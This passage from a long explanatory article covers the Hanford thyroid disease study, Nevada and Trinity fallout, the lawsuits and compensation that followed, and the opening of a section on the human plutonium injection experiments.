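| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid cancer | 19 (14) | +0.2 | below −0.1 to +1.7 |
| Benign nodules (lumps) | 249 (235) | −0.8 | below −2.2 to +4.1 |
| Underactive thyroid | 267 (246) | −0.6 | below −1.6 to +4.7 |
| Autoimmune thyroiditis | 625 (582) | −2.6 | below −5.7 to +4.4 |
| Overactive thyroid | 161 (155) | +1.1 | below −0.8 to +5.2 |
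| Any abnormality on ultrasound | 1,596 (1,481) | +3.1 | −5.9 to +11.6 |

None of the 14 main outcomes rose significantly with dose. Nine of the 13 slopes that the researchers could estimate were slightly negative, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because several outcomes overlap.

Blood calcium fell slightly as dose rose, and the trend remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers could not explain it, but even the highest doses corresponded to normal calcium levels. Some ultrasound abnormalities also appeared to increase with dose when the researchers excluded the people with the highest doses. They thought this was very unlikely to be a real effect because it appeared only in exploratory analyses and the number and size of the abnormalities did not increase with dose.

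Many participants did have thyroid disease, and ultrasound found something unusual in nearly half. Residents understandably compared those numbers with what they knew of other places, and some argued that the study needed an unexposed control group. The Council disagreed. Careful screening finds disease that ordinary medical care would miss for years, so a screened group will look sicker than an unscreened one wherever it lives. Comparing people with high and low doses within the same study avoids that problem, provided the dose estimates are accurate enough to tell the two groups apart.

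The results appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on December 1, 2004, as the Health Physics Society's *Society News Archive* (2004) reported. The conclusions had not changed. A later review, *Hypothyroidism after radiation exposure*, gives the journal paper's P value for underactive thyroid as 0.61, the same as in the 2002 report. (A P value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong by chance if there is no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.)

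### The dispute over statistical power

A null result is weak evidence against an effect unless the study would probably have detected one. Statistical power is the probability that a study produces a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. In their draft report of January 1999, the researchers estimated the power at above 90 percent for many of the diseases, and they presented the findings to the public with matching confidence.

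The release of the study's findings went badly. The *New York Times* obtained them before most of the briefings around Hanford, and citizens' groups that had cooperated with the study for years learned of them by telephone only hours before the press conference. Tim Connor, who had found the drawing of the iodine plume in 1986, was among those who objected. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, an advocate's account, he and a colleague took the CDC a protest letter with more than 22 signatures from citizens' groups around the country.

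The Council's scientists largely agreed with the protesters about the certainty of the findings, concluding that the draft had overstated the study's statistical power, "perhaps substantially". One problem was the small number of cancers. On the researchers' own assumptions, about 34 participants would have had thyroid cancer, 15 because of the Hanford releases and 19 from other causes. The draft did not give these figures. Doctors eventually found 20 cancers, close to the 19 expected if the releases had no effect. But the figure of 19 depended on an assumption about how much cancer intensive screening would uncover, and statistics based on so few cases are uncertain.

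The more technical objection concerned the type of error in the doses. Suppose researchers give every child on a street the street's average dose. The true doses scatter around that average, but on average the assigned dose is right, so the slope between dose and disease comes out about right too. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Now suppose instead that each mother reports her own child's milk, and some remember four glasses a day when it was one. The people with the highest recorded doses will then include many whose doses were really moderate. This is classical error, and it flattens the slope:

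$$\text{measured slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\text{variance of true doses}}{\text{variance of true doses} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If the errors vary as much as the true doses, the measured slope is half the real one, and 15 extra cancers would look like seven or eight. The draft's power calculation had treated all the dose error as Berkson error. The Council also pointed out that disease rates tended to be higher in the low-dose counties for reasons unrelated to Hanford, which could push the slopes downward and might explain why so many were negative.

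An error that changes everyone's dose by the same proportion has different consequences. If Hanford released 30 percent more iodine than the project estimated, every dose rises by 30 percent and the ranking of participants stays the same. A real effect would then have been easier to detect than the researchers assumed, which makes the null result more persuasive. If the project overestimated how much iodine passes into milk, the true doses were lower and the null result is less persuasive. Critics who argued that the project had underestimated the releases were therefore not necessarily strengthening the case that the study had missed a real effect.

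Davis and colleagues answered most of these criticisms in their final report in 2002. They added confidence intervals, repeated the analysis with each of the 100 sets of doses, and used a second method to correct for the flattening. They also set the calculated doses aside and compared people by where they had lived and how much milk they drank. They found no significant increase in disease in any of these analyses. They then simulated the effect of dose errors on the study's power, which fell only modestly. For thyroid cancer, the study still had about an 86 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the risk at the average dose. For nodules, it had a similar chance of detecting a 30 percent increase.

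This reply is good but probably incomplete. The simulations appear to have used the dose program's uncertainty estimates, which the Council had already said were too small, partly because they left out much of the error in people's memories of how much milk they drank. The comparison by milk consumption relies on the same memories, so it has the same problem. The comparison by place avoids this problem, but doses varied so much within each county that place is a crude guide to dose. The true power was therefore probably below 86 percent, though nobody can now determine by how much.

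Many participants' estimated thyroid doses from Nevada bomb test fallout were at least as large as their Hanford doses. Taking the Nevada doses into account did not change the results.

### What the null result rules out

The confidence interval for thyroid cancer gives a rough idea of how many cases could still be due to Hanford. Multiplying the slope by the average dose and the number of people gives the number of extra cancers it implies:

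$$0.002 \times 0.174 \times 3{,}191 \approx 1 \qquad\qquad 0.017 \times 0.174 \times 3{,}191 \approx 9$$

The best estimate is that Hanford caused about one of the 14 thyroid cancers among participants with calculated doses, and the upper limit is about nine. That limit would be higher if the interval fully reflected the errors in the doses. The study is therefore compatible with anything from no effect to Hanford having caused more than half of these cancers. It does seem to rule out a much larger effect, such as the one the researchers had used for comparison, which came from a study of children in the path of Nevada fallout. That study had suggested, after correction for dose errors, that one gray multiplied the risk of thyroid cancer by between 17 and 25. But its result for cancer alone was not statistically significant, so ruling out an effect that large was not a demanding test.

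The Council concluded that the data rule out large effects but not small ones, and the researchers' final wording was close to that. The clinics saw only people born in seven counties over seven years, so a small effect on each person could still have added a fair number of cases across the whole exposed population.

The study also did not cover members of nine Native American tribes and nations in the region, although Congress had asked for them to be included. Many ate traditional diets and moved with the seasons, which the dose program did not model. Davis and colleagues calculated that even a study of 6,426 tribal members would have had only a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and advised that a study of the same design was not feasible.

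The study also could not show what caused any one person's disease. The CDC makes this point in its guide for the public, but the Council thought the 1999 briefings had given too little information to families who were already ill.

### Chernobyl and Hanford

When Davis and colleagues finished their report, studies of Chernobyl had shown a dramatic rise in childhood thyroid cancer but had not yet linked it to individual doses. Later studies found that the risk rose with an individual's dose of iodine-131, which makes it hard to argue that iodine-131 from Hanford could not have caused harm.

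The doses in the Chernobyl studies were much higher. *Measures of Thyroid Function among Belarusian Children and Adolescents Exposed to Iodine-131* covers 10,827 people, with a mean dose of 0.54 grays. About 1,500 of them received more than one gray, compared with 24 in the Hanford study. People with high doses contribute most of the information about how effects change with dose, so the Belarusian data were far more informative about that relationship.

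The CDC lists other differences between Chernobyl and Hanford. Children near Chernobyl received their doses over days or weeks, while exposure at Hanford lasted months or years, and a slower dose may do less damage. Chernobyl also released a wider mix of radioactive substances, and many of the children there had little iodine in their diets, which makes the thyroid absorb more radioactive iodine. Studies of patients who received iodine-131 for diagnosis offer some reassurance. They found no increase in thyroid cancer at doses typically higher than Hanford's, but most of the patients were adults.

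The two sets of results conflict very little, and underactive thyroid is the clearest example. *Subclinical Hypothyroidism after Radioiodine Exposure*, from a large Ukrainian cohort, reports that the odds of a mild form of the condition rose by about 10 percent per gray. The trend was significant over the whole range of doses but not among people who had received less than two grays. At Hanford's average dose, a 10 percent rise per gray would add about four cases to the 246 in the Hanford study, far too few to notice. Expressed as in the table above, that rise is a slope of about +0.7, well within the Hanford interval. The effect may also fade with time. The review *Radiation-related thyroid autoimmunity and dysfunction* describes a study of 300 people exposed at Chernobyl as small children, whose thyroid function 26 to 28 years later did not differ significantly from that of a comparison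 group.

The iodine released from Hanford therefore most likely caused some thyroid cancers, and perhaps some other thyroid disease, but too few cases to detect above the normal rate.

### In court

More than 2,000 people sued the companies that had run Hanford, starting in 1990. For a court, the hard question was whether the iodine had caused a particular person's illness, which is exactly what epidemiology cannot determine. What it can offer is a probability. If a dose multiplies the risk of a disease by $R$, the share of cases at that dose that the radiation accounts for is roughly

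$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

This probability exceeds one half, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only when the dose at least doubles the risk. The trial court at first required plaintiffs to show that they had received such a "doubling dose". In 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned that requirement. It held that plaintiffs first had to show only that the radiation could cause their illnesses, and could then use other evidence to prove that it had.

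A doubling of risk at the average dose is about the smallest effect on thyroid cancer that the Hanford study could reliably detect. Under a strict rule requiring patients to show that exposure had at least doubled their risk, a smaller effect could have caused cancers without any of the patients being able to win in court.

In 2005 six plaintiffs took their claims to trial in Spokane as test cases. The jury found for two people with thyroid cancer and awarded them a total of just over half a million dollars. It rejected the claims of three people with other thyroid disease and could not agree on a third cancer patient, who lost at a second trial later that year. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards. It rejected the companies' argument that working for the government had made them immune, and held them strictly liable, so plaintiffs did not have to prove negligence.

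Even so, the rulings did not lead to quick payment. Lawyers settled or dropped the remaining claims over the following years, and the last cases ended in 2015, a quarter-century after the first. Taxpayers bore the cost, as they had at Fernald.

### What the delay did to the evidence

By the time anyone could study the releases, much of the evidence was gone. Researchers made 1,259 requests for participants' old medical records and received nothing for 464 of them. In 102 cases the doctor had died, retired or could not be located, and in 128 the records no longer existed or the provider could not find them. Of the original 5,199 people, 543 had died. The researchers obtained 504 death certificates, none of which listed a thyroid disease as a cause.

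The gaps in the medical records probably had a limited effect on the findings, because a clinic examination could usually show whether someone had the disease. The gaps in the dose evidence mattered far more. The researchers chose people born in the 1940s partly because their mothers were more likely to be alive to interview than the mothers of older residents, but in 26 percent of the interviews they still had to rely on someone other than the mother.

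Hanford could have collected better evidence at the time by directly measuring a few hundred children with the kind of probe that Karl Herde held over farm animals' thyroids in 1946. Soviet teams took such readings from many children in the weeks after Chernobyl, and the later Ukrainian and Belarusian studies drew their participants from people who had been measured. At Hanford, a survey of children would have alerted their parents, and by 1986 it was decades too late to take the measurements.

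Not all of this damage was due to secrecy. Doctors everywhere discard old records, and a study in the 1950s would have had no ultrasound and would have been too early to find most of the cancers. Another 16 years passed between the release of the documents and the final report. But if Hanford had published its releases in the early 1950s, parents could have described their children's milk while the children were still drinking it, and scientists could have kept those answers until the cancers had time to develop. Faulty memories of milk tend to make the link between dose and disease look weaker, so secrecy made it more likely that a study would find no effect, whether or not the iodine had done harm.

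## What were people downwind of the bomb tests told, and what harm has been measured?

People in southern Utah could see the flash of a Nevada bomb test, and sometimes the dust cloud that followed. They relied on the AEC to tell them what was in the dust, and it kept saying the dust was harmless while making little effort to find out how much of it they had swallowed. Later studies found more leukemia and thyroid tumors than expected among people exposed as children, but the numbers of cases are small, and researchers still disagree about how much of the excess came from fallout.

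### The first test

Manhattan Project scientists exploded the first nuclear device on July 16, 1945, from a 100-foot tower in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. The Army did not warn or evacuate people living nearby. When people asked about the flash, the Alamogordo air base announced that an ammunition magazine had blown up.

Monitors followed the bomb cloud by car and measured fallout, the radioactive dust that dropped from it. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told General Groves that the fallout had been potentially very dangerous over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended at least 150 miles of empty land around any future test of that size. Cattle near the site developed burns on their backs where the dust had settled.

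The Nevada Test Site, which President Truman approved in December 1950, fell far short of Warren's standard. Las Vegas was about 65 miles away and St. George, Utah, about 135. But the site was convenient for the weapons laboratories, and the Korean War seemed to threaten the AEC's existing test range in the Pacific. Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC set off roughly 100 nuclear explosions in the open air at the Nevada site. As the CDC explains, these devices had low yields, so their clouds stayed in the lower atmosphere and more of the fallout came down within the United States.

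### Where the fallout went

Test officials could delay a shot until seconds before firing, and written weather rules required them to give special consideration to "major populated areas such as Salt Lake City". The federal judge who later heard the residents' claims in *Allen v. United States* (Jenkins, 1984) found that officials also worried constantly about Las Vegas and Los Angeles. Ruling out winds toward the cities left them with winds toward southern Utah, northern Arizona and the emptier parts of Nevada. At least 29 of the tests through October 1958 dropped significant measured fallout on Utah.

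Jenkins did not think the timing of the shots was negligent, because fallout over Los Angeles would have put far more people at risk. But the policy repeatedly exposed the same few thousand people, which was a strong reason to monitor them closely and tell them how to protect themselves.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did a poor job of both informing people downwind and measuring the harm to them. It gave nearby residents no advance notice of the first Nevada test, in January 1951. Snow carrying fallout from that month's tests fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak made film that radiation could fog. According to a U.S. senator at a 1997 hearing, the AEC then agreed to send film manufacturers fallout forecasts. It offered people who lived near the test site reassurance, telling them in a 1957 booklet, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

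### Shot Harry

The AEC fired Harry, the ninth of eleven shots in that spring's Upshot-Knothole series, at about 5 a.m. on May 19, 1953. The device sat on a 300-foot tower and had a yield of 32 kilotons, about twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs*, a history of the test, Katherine Good (2016) writes that a change in the wind concentrated the fallout on St. George, a town of about 4,500 people.

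Frank Butrico, the AEC's radiation monitor there, got readings that reached a dangerous level at around 9 a.m. He called William Johnson at the test site, who gave him no clear instructions, so he went to see the mayor. The cloud passed overhead while they talked. By noon Butrico had taken the test site's advice to shower and put on clean clothes. He did not pass the advice on to anyone in town, which he later regretted.

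Accounts of the warning differ. The AEC said residents stayed indoors from about 9:30 to 11:30 a.m. Good writes that the AEC recommended staying indoors for three hours that afternoon. RallyPoint's *dirty harry put radiation needle off the dial*, a repost of an article on the later trial, puts the radio announcement at 10:15 and gives Butrico's estimate of the peak as 320 milliroentgens an hour for about 20 minutes. (A roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays, and one roentgen gives a person very roughly one rad.) Rice (2023), in *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature*, describes allegations that the AEC falsified its report to make the protective measures look faster and more effective than they were. If the cloud arrived during Butrico's talk with the mayor, the warning came too late to prevent the heaviest exposure. Even the AEC's defenders later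 conceded that sheltering had not prevented a large fraction of the potential whole-body dose.

Butrico's instructions were to tell residents that radioactivity was "a little above normal" and not harmful. Two days after the shot, a Cedar City newspaper, in *Atomic Fall Out* (1953), pointed out that the AEC had called the fallout harmless while asking families to stay inside. It also asked whether the radiation would "come and go" or accumulate in people's bodies. The AEC had no measurements that could answer this question.

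AEC officials worried more about public opinion. At a meeting on May 22, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert said that "a serious psychological problem has arisen". He thought that one more unforeseen incident could end testing in the United States and that the AEC should study alternatives to Nevada. The tests continued, and when the commissioners discussed fallout again in February 1955, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the tests always seemed to "plaster" St. George. Commissioner Thomas Murray insisted that nothing should interfere with the test series.

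### What nobody measured

The AEC later estimated that fallout from the Harry test would give a person living in St. George about 2.5 rads over a lifetime. That figure covers radiation from dust on the ground and leaves out anything people ate, drank or breathed in.

Jenkins called it "an astounding fact" that from 1951 through 1962 the safety program never made a concerted effort to measure contamination inside individual residents' bodies. Even random sampling on any scale began only in 1957. Closer monitoring was possible. At Oak Ridge, which handled a tiny fraction of the radioactive material that a bomb released, health staff carried instruments into neighbors' homes and cleaned up any contamination they found. Nobody checked the thyroids of children in St. George for iodine, although simple detectors could measure it.

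After the Harry test, monitors chose not to take some milk samples, to avoid alarming the public. Technicians heated the samples they did have until the milk turned to ash, which drove off much of the iodine they most needed to measure. The off-site team had left by June 9, three weeks after the test, when about a sixth of the iodine-131 from Harry remained.

In 1962 Arthur Wolff of the U.S. Public Health Service wrote to a colleague that milk around Cedar City in May 1953 must have contained about as much iodine as milk near Windscale, the British reactor that caught fire in 1957. The British monitored milk for nearly two months after that fire. In Utah, Wolff wrote, "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture then".

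Scientists could only estimate the doses afterward. One calculation found that infants in St. George received a thyroid dose of 68 rads from the Harry test. Harold Knapp, then at the AEC, estimated 120 to 440 rads, and a citizens' group of scientists in St. Louis estimated 100 to 700. A dose to one small gland is not directly comparable to the AEC's 2.5 rads for the whole body. Even the lowest thyroid estimate, though, is about seven times the median dose in the Hanford thyroid study.

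### The sheep

Ranchers noticed the damage first. In the spring of 1953, 11,710 sheep were grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the test site, and 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer. These figures come from *Bulloch v. United States* (Christensen, 1982), written by the federal judge who heard the ranchers' case twice, 26 years apart.

In January 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that fallout had not caused the sheep deaths. At the first trial, in 1956, government experts blamed cold weather, poor grazing and disease, and testified that the sheep could not have received more than 5 roentgens. Judge Christensen ruled for the government, though some of the evidence bothered him. Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed documents he had not seen, and the ranchers asked him to set aside his ruling.

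The most important one described experiments at Hanford in which the scientist Leo Bustad had fed iodine-131 to pregnant ewes. Christensen compared Bustad's results with what Monroe Holmes, a Public Health Service veterinarian, had seen on the range in 1953.

| | Hanford experiments | Ranchers' herds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stillbirths | 4 of 9 lambs | Most lambs |
| Size | Survivors weighed half as much as lambs in other groups | About half the normal size |
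| Strength | Only 1 of 6 lambs could stand and nurse unaided | Weak and barely able to stand or nurse |
| Ewes' milk | Too little to feed the lambs | Little or none |

The row on strength comes from ewes that ate 135 microcuries of radioactive iodine a day, and the other Hanford results come from ewes that had eaten 240 microcuries a day for well over a year. No one ever settled whether sheep on the range could have eaten anything like that much.

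Christensen also distrusted the 5-roentgen limit. An AEC staff report mentioned readings of 2 to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the backs of surviving sheep without adding that the investigators had taken them 26 days after exposure. Fallout is a mixture of isotopes, and its overall radiation rate $R$ falls roughly as

$$R(t) = R_1 \, t^{-1.2}$$

where $t$ is the time since the explosion in hours and $R_1$ is the rate after one hour. Working backward, 2 to 4 milliroentgens an hour at 26 days means about 500 to 1,050 at six hours. The total exposure from arrival time $t_a$ onward is the area under the curve:

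$$\int_{t_a}^{\infty} R_1 \, t^{-1.2} \, dt = 5 \, t_a \, R(t_a)$$

If the dust landed after six hours and stayed in the wool, the total dose was between 16 and 32 roentgens, three to six times the government's limit. Christensen put it at 30 to 100 roentgens or more, which is possible if much of the dust had fallen off before anyone measured it. However, a reading taken on the fleece probably overstates the dose to the whole animal.

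He also found that the government had pressured its own veterinarians. Two of them, Robert Veenstra and Robert Thompsett, had concluded in 1953 that radiation contributed to the deaths. Before the trial, Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who was helping the government's lawyers, sent Thompsett a "model letter" retracting that opinion, and Thompsett signed it with minor changes. Trum also spent three hours with Veenstra, who afterward wrote two letters dated the same day, one defending his view and the other abandoning it. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation disagreed with the AEC's report, the government answered that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". In 1982 Christensen held that all this amounted to fraud on the court and ordered a new trial.

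The trial never took place. The federal appeals court reversed him in 1985, with two judges dissenting. Seth (1985), in *Bulloch v. United States*, wrote for the majority that the ranchers had had access to all the data in 1956 and had chosen not to use some of it. The surviving witnesses denied any pressure. The experts considered it decisive that Bustad's ewes had developed thyroid damage and the Utah ewes had not. The losses had also begun before the Harry test, although after an earlier one.

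Both judges accepted that the study released to the ranchers listed Bustad's lamb report in its references. Christensen thought this hid the report, but Seth thought it gave the ranchers fair notice. Seth's reading seems generous to a government that knew what the report contained and told the court something different. But fraud on the court requires something close to corrupting the judge, and withholding evidence from the other side does not normally qualify.

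The appeals court's reasons do not settle what killed the sheep either. Ranchers had disposed of the carcasses before the first investigators arrived, so the veterinarians examined survivors. The survivors' healthy thyroids are weak evidence about the ewes that died, especially because fallout landed in patches. Malnutrition and cold probably contributed to the deaths, and fallout plausibly did too, but nobody can now test whether it did.

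### Leukemia

Leukemia usually appears sooner after radiation exposure than other cancers, so researchers looked for it first. In 1979 Joseph Lyon and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of leukemia deaths among Utah children under 15 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the counties with heavy fallout, children who had grown up during the tests died of leukemia at 2.44 times the rate of those who had grown up before or after (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 5.03). Thirty-two died, compared with about 13 expected at the lower rate.

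The weak point of Lyon's study was its comparison rate. The leukemia rate among unexposed children in those counties was about half the national rate, for no known reason, and among exposed children it rose to only slightly above the national rate. Charles Land of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and his colleagues reexamined the question in *Science* in 1984 using national death records. They found no link to fallout and argued that Lyon's result came from an unusually low leukemia rate in southern Utah in the late 1940s. But in 1987 the same group studied southwestern Utah alone and found 62 leukemia deaths, 1.45 times as many as expected. Among children the ratio was 2.84, though this was based on only nine deaths. They found no excess of any other cancer.

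All these studies compared whole counties, so they could not show whether the people who died had received more fallout than their neighbors. In a 1990 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Walter Stevens and colleagues estimated the bone marrow dose of each of 1,177 people who had died of leukemia in Utah and 5,330 who had died of other causes. They studied only Mormons because the church's records showed where its members had lived. Across the whole group, leukemia rose slightly with dose, but the trend was not statistically significant. For people under 20 when exposed, the odds of dying of acute leukemia before 1964 were 7.8 times as high in the highest dose group as in the lowest, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 32.

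This result is more believable than most striking results in small subgroups, which usually deserve suspicion because researchers who check many subgroups will find some excess by chance. Studies of the atomic bomb survivors in Japan had already shown that leukemia appears within a few years of exposure and that children are the most sensitive. But the confidence interval is so wide that 7.8 is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

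### Thyroid disease

The thyroid evidence comes mainly from a group of schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona. The Public Health Service first examined them in the 1960s and found no clear excess of disease. Doctors re-examined participants in 1985 and 1986 for a follow-up study, which Richard Kerber and colleagues published in 1993. Interviewers also asked about the milk and vegetables the participants had consumed in the 1950s. The researchers had enough information to analyze 2,473 of the 4,818 children.

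Thyroid doses ranged from zero to 4,600 milligrays, with an average of 170 in Utah. Kerber's team found 19 thyroid tumors, eight of them cancers. The risk of having a tumor of either kind rose significantly with dose, and the 169 people who had received more than 400 milligrays had 3.4 times the risk of the group with the lowest doses. The risk of cancer alone also rose with dose, but the trend was not statistically significant. In 2006 Lyon and colleagues corrected errors in the dose estimates, and the trend became steeper. They also found that thyroiditis, an inflammation of the gland, rose with dose.

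The Hanford study found neither effect in a larger group with a similar average dose. The results may differ because the fallout reached children in bursts over a few days, while the Hanford iodine arrived over months. Chance may explain as much of the difference, since a few more or fewer tumors would have changed the Utah result considerably. Together, the studies suggest a real but fairly modest risk, probably smaller than the Utah results alone suggest.

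### The national estimate

Congress ordered the NCI in 1983 to estimate how much iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had reached Americans. The NCI reported in 1997 that the tests had released about 150 million curies, some 200 times as much as Hanford released in its whole history. The average thyroid dose across 160 million people was about 2 rads, but in the hardest-hit counties it was between 5 and 16. Many of these counties were hundreds of miles from the test site, in Idaho and Montana, where rain had brought the iodine down on pasture. Small children typically received three to seven times their county's average.

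The NCI, a civilian health agency with no weapons program to protect, took 14 years to publish its results. Senate investigators blamed poor management and a lack of interest in telling the public, and classification had little to do with the delay. The agency had finished most of the calculations by the early 1990s but held the results for several years, by which time the youngest people exposed were in their thirties.

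In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine and the National Research Council reviewed the work. The range for the number of extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed was 11,300 to 212,000, with a central estimate of 49,000 from Land at the NCI. These are projections, which multiply estimated doses by risk factors from other exposed groups. The central figure implies an average lifetime risk per gray of

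$$\frac{49{,}000}{160{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02} \approx 1.5\%$$

The upper end of the Hanford interval for thyroid cancer was 1.7 percentage points per gray, in people exposed as small children and followed to about age 50. This interval is compatible with the national range, but the Hanford data make the top of that range look unlikely.

In 1998, Ethel Gilbert and colleagues at the NCI looked for the extra cancers directly by comparing thyroid cancer rates across counties with different doses. They found no increase with total dose, but some sign of an increase among people exposed before their first birthday. County comparisons are too crude for these results to refute the projection. The committee advised against screening the public because most thyroid cancer is treatable and screening leads to unnecessary operations.

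### Trinity, 75 years later

The 1997 estimates left out Trinity, the test in New Mexico, which the NCI covered in a separate study published in 2020. As with the Hanford project, nobody had measured milk or food at the time, so the researchers modeled exposure through 13 kinds of food and sources of water during the first year, when people received over 90 percent of their lifetime dose. They projected the following cancers among about 581,000 New Mexico residents between 1945 and 2034.

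| Cancer | Extra cases (90% interval) | Share of all such cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid | 80 to 530 | 3.6% to 20% |
| Other solid cancers, except most skin cancers | 210 to 460 | 0.12% to 0.25% |
| Leukemia, except one chronic type | 0 to 10 | 0.02% to 0.31% |

Trinity accounts for 17 to 58 percent of thyroid cancers in the five counties with the most fallout. The researchers concluded that nearly all cases of other cancers would have occurred without the fallout. Many residents find this hard to accept. The dose estimates rest on limited data, but the models would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for fallout to have caused most of the cancer in the state.

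In 2023 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues mapped the fallout by combining government data on the explosions with reconstructed weather records. Earth Genome's project page, *Revisiting Nuclear Test Fallout*, describes hourly estimates for every 10 kilometers of the contiguous United States for five days after each of 94 tests. The researchers found that Trinity's fallout reached 46 states within ten days. Discover's *How The Trinity Nuclear Test Spread Radioactive Fallout Across America* notes that the maps agree with earlier work on areas known to be heavily contaminated, but also show places where nobody had realized the fallout was significant.

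For these maps, Philippe's team estimated how much radioactive material fell in each place, whereas the NCI projected the number of cancers. The maps don't show whether people in those places drank fresh milk, and they don't provide a new count of cancers. They are still a good reason to check who was exposed outside the official downwind counties.

### *Allen v. United States*

In 1979 nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries. They accused the AEC of failing to monitor the fallout properly and to warn them about it. After a trial in 1982, Judge Jenkins decided 24 of the claims as test cases. He ruled for the government on 14 and against it on nine, and left one open.

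The government can be sued only where it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gave that consent, but made an exception for any "discretionary function", meaning a decision in which officials have room for policy judgment. The exception applies even if they abuse their discretion. Jenkins accepted that it covered the decision to test bombs in Nevada and the design of each device. He thought it did not cover the staff who did the monitoring and issued warnings, because their work did not involve making policy.

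Weeks after his ruling, the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about airline safety inspections, holding that the nature of a decision matters, not the rank of the person making it. On appeal, Logan (1987) applied this in *Allen v. United States* and reversed all nine awards. The law required the AEC to protect health but left it to decide how. Its safety plans were therefore discretionary, and the plaintiffs could not identify a specific instruction that the test staff had disobeyed. Logan wrote that the government probably could have made better plans, but that this was "insufficient" for liability. He did not consider whether the fallout had caused the cancers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988 (*Roberts v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 1989).

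Under the ruling, the AEC was immune for skipping the milk samples after Harry, but it might have been liable if it had adopted a strict rule that monitors must test milk after every shot. Monroe McKay, one of the appeals judges, agreed with the outcome but complained that "the king can do no wrong" was still the law.

The Hanford plaintiffs did better partly because they could sue the companies that ran the plant. Congress ruled out such suits over the bomb tests in 1984, when it made the federal government the sole defendant in place of its test contractors.

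### Compensation without proof

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990 and apologized to the people it covered. The Act offered $50,000 to downwinders, $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests on site, and $100,000 to uranium miners. To qualify, a downwinder had to have lived in certain counties of Utah, Nevada or Arizona during the tests and later developed a cancer on the Act's list. Congress widened the list in 2000. The program lapsed in June 2024, and for a year nobody could apply.

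Congress revived the compensation program in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law. Payments to downwinders rose to $100,000, and the program now covers all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico, including people exposed to the Trinity test. It also covers some communities that lived with waste from the Manhattan Project. On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the renewed law. It had received over 67,000 claims since July 4, 2025, and approved over 14,000 of them.

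These payments are not evidence that fallout caused the illnesses. The law was meant as an alternative to suing and does not require proof of causation, according to Idaho Statesman's *After long fight, Idaho Downwinders stricken by cancer can get compensation*. Claimants have to prove that they lived in the right place at the right time and had a cancer on the list, but not that they received any particular dose. The Justice Department describes their exposure as "presumed". Proving an old address is often the hard part. Idaho Capital Sun's *The government is paying Idahoans who got sick after nuclear bomb tests* (2026) reports that between 50 and 100 people a week were asking the University of Idaho's library for help, mostly to find their families in old phone books.

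By the NCI's estimates, most of the New Mexicans who qualify for compensation would have had cancer without Trinity. Paying them is still reasonable, because no test can identify which cancers came from fallout. A program that required individual proof would have denied almost everyone, including the people whom fallout did make ill.

The boundaries are harder to defend. Four of the five counties with the highest estimated doses are in Idaho, which was not covered until 2025. The fifth is Meagher County, Montana. Montana is still excluded, as are Colorado, Guam, parts of Nevada and Arizona, and the people downwind of Hanford. The list of qualifying cancers also leaves some people out. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) quotes Tina Cordova, who leads a group of Trinity downwinders, on friends and relatives who cannot claim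 compensation because they have prostate, bone, skin or kidney cancer.

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties announced a bill that would cover more places and illnesses, raise the payment to $150,000, and accept sworn statements from people whose medical records no longer exist. It would also give people another 15 years to apply. The current deadline is the end of 2027.

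## What were the human radiation experiments, and why were they hidden?

In the human radiation experiments, researchers deliberately exposed people to radiation, whereas people downwind of Hanford and the Nevada Test Site were exposed as a side effect of making and testing weapons. The federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 of these experiments between 1944 and 1974, according to ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. Most used small amounts of radioactive material to study how the body works, and they probably hurt nobody. Researchers published many of them in medical journals. But some put patients at serious risk, and others used people who had not agreed to take part. In the best-documented case, the plutonium injections, officials wrote that they were keeping the experiment secret because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

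### The plutonium injections

People who worked with plutonium sometimes absorbed it, and their doctors could not easily tell how much. Plutonium inside the body is hard to detect from outside, but a little of it leaves in the urine every day. If scientists know what fraction $f(t)$ of the original amount leaves on day $t$, they can work backward from the amount $U(t)$ in that day's urine to the amount $A$ that the worker absorbed:

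$$A = \frac{U(t)}{f(t)}$$

According to the Nuclear Museum, Manhattan Project researchers injected people with known amounts of plutonium to measure that fraction. Between April 1945 and July 1947, they injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium. They did not expect any of the patients to benefit.

ACHRE pieced together what the plutonium patients had heard, partly from interviews that the AEC recorded during an internal inquiry in 1974.

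| Where | What patients apparently heard | Risk of a later cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | Nothing; a doctor who claimed to have given the injection reported that the patient had not consented | Probably small; the one patient, Ebb Cade, was in his early fifties and apparently healthy |
| Chicago | That the substance was "not necessarily" for their own benefit but might help others | None; all three seemed to be terminally ill |
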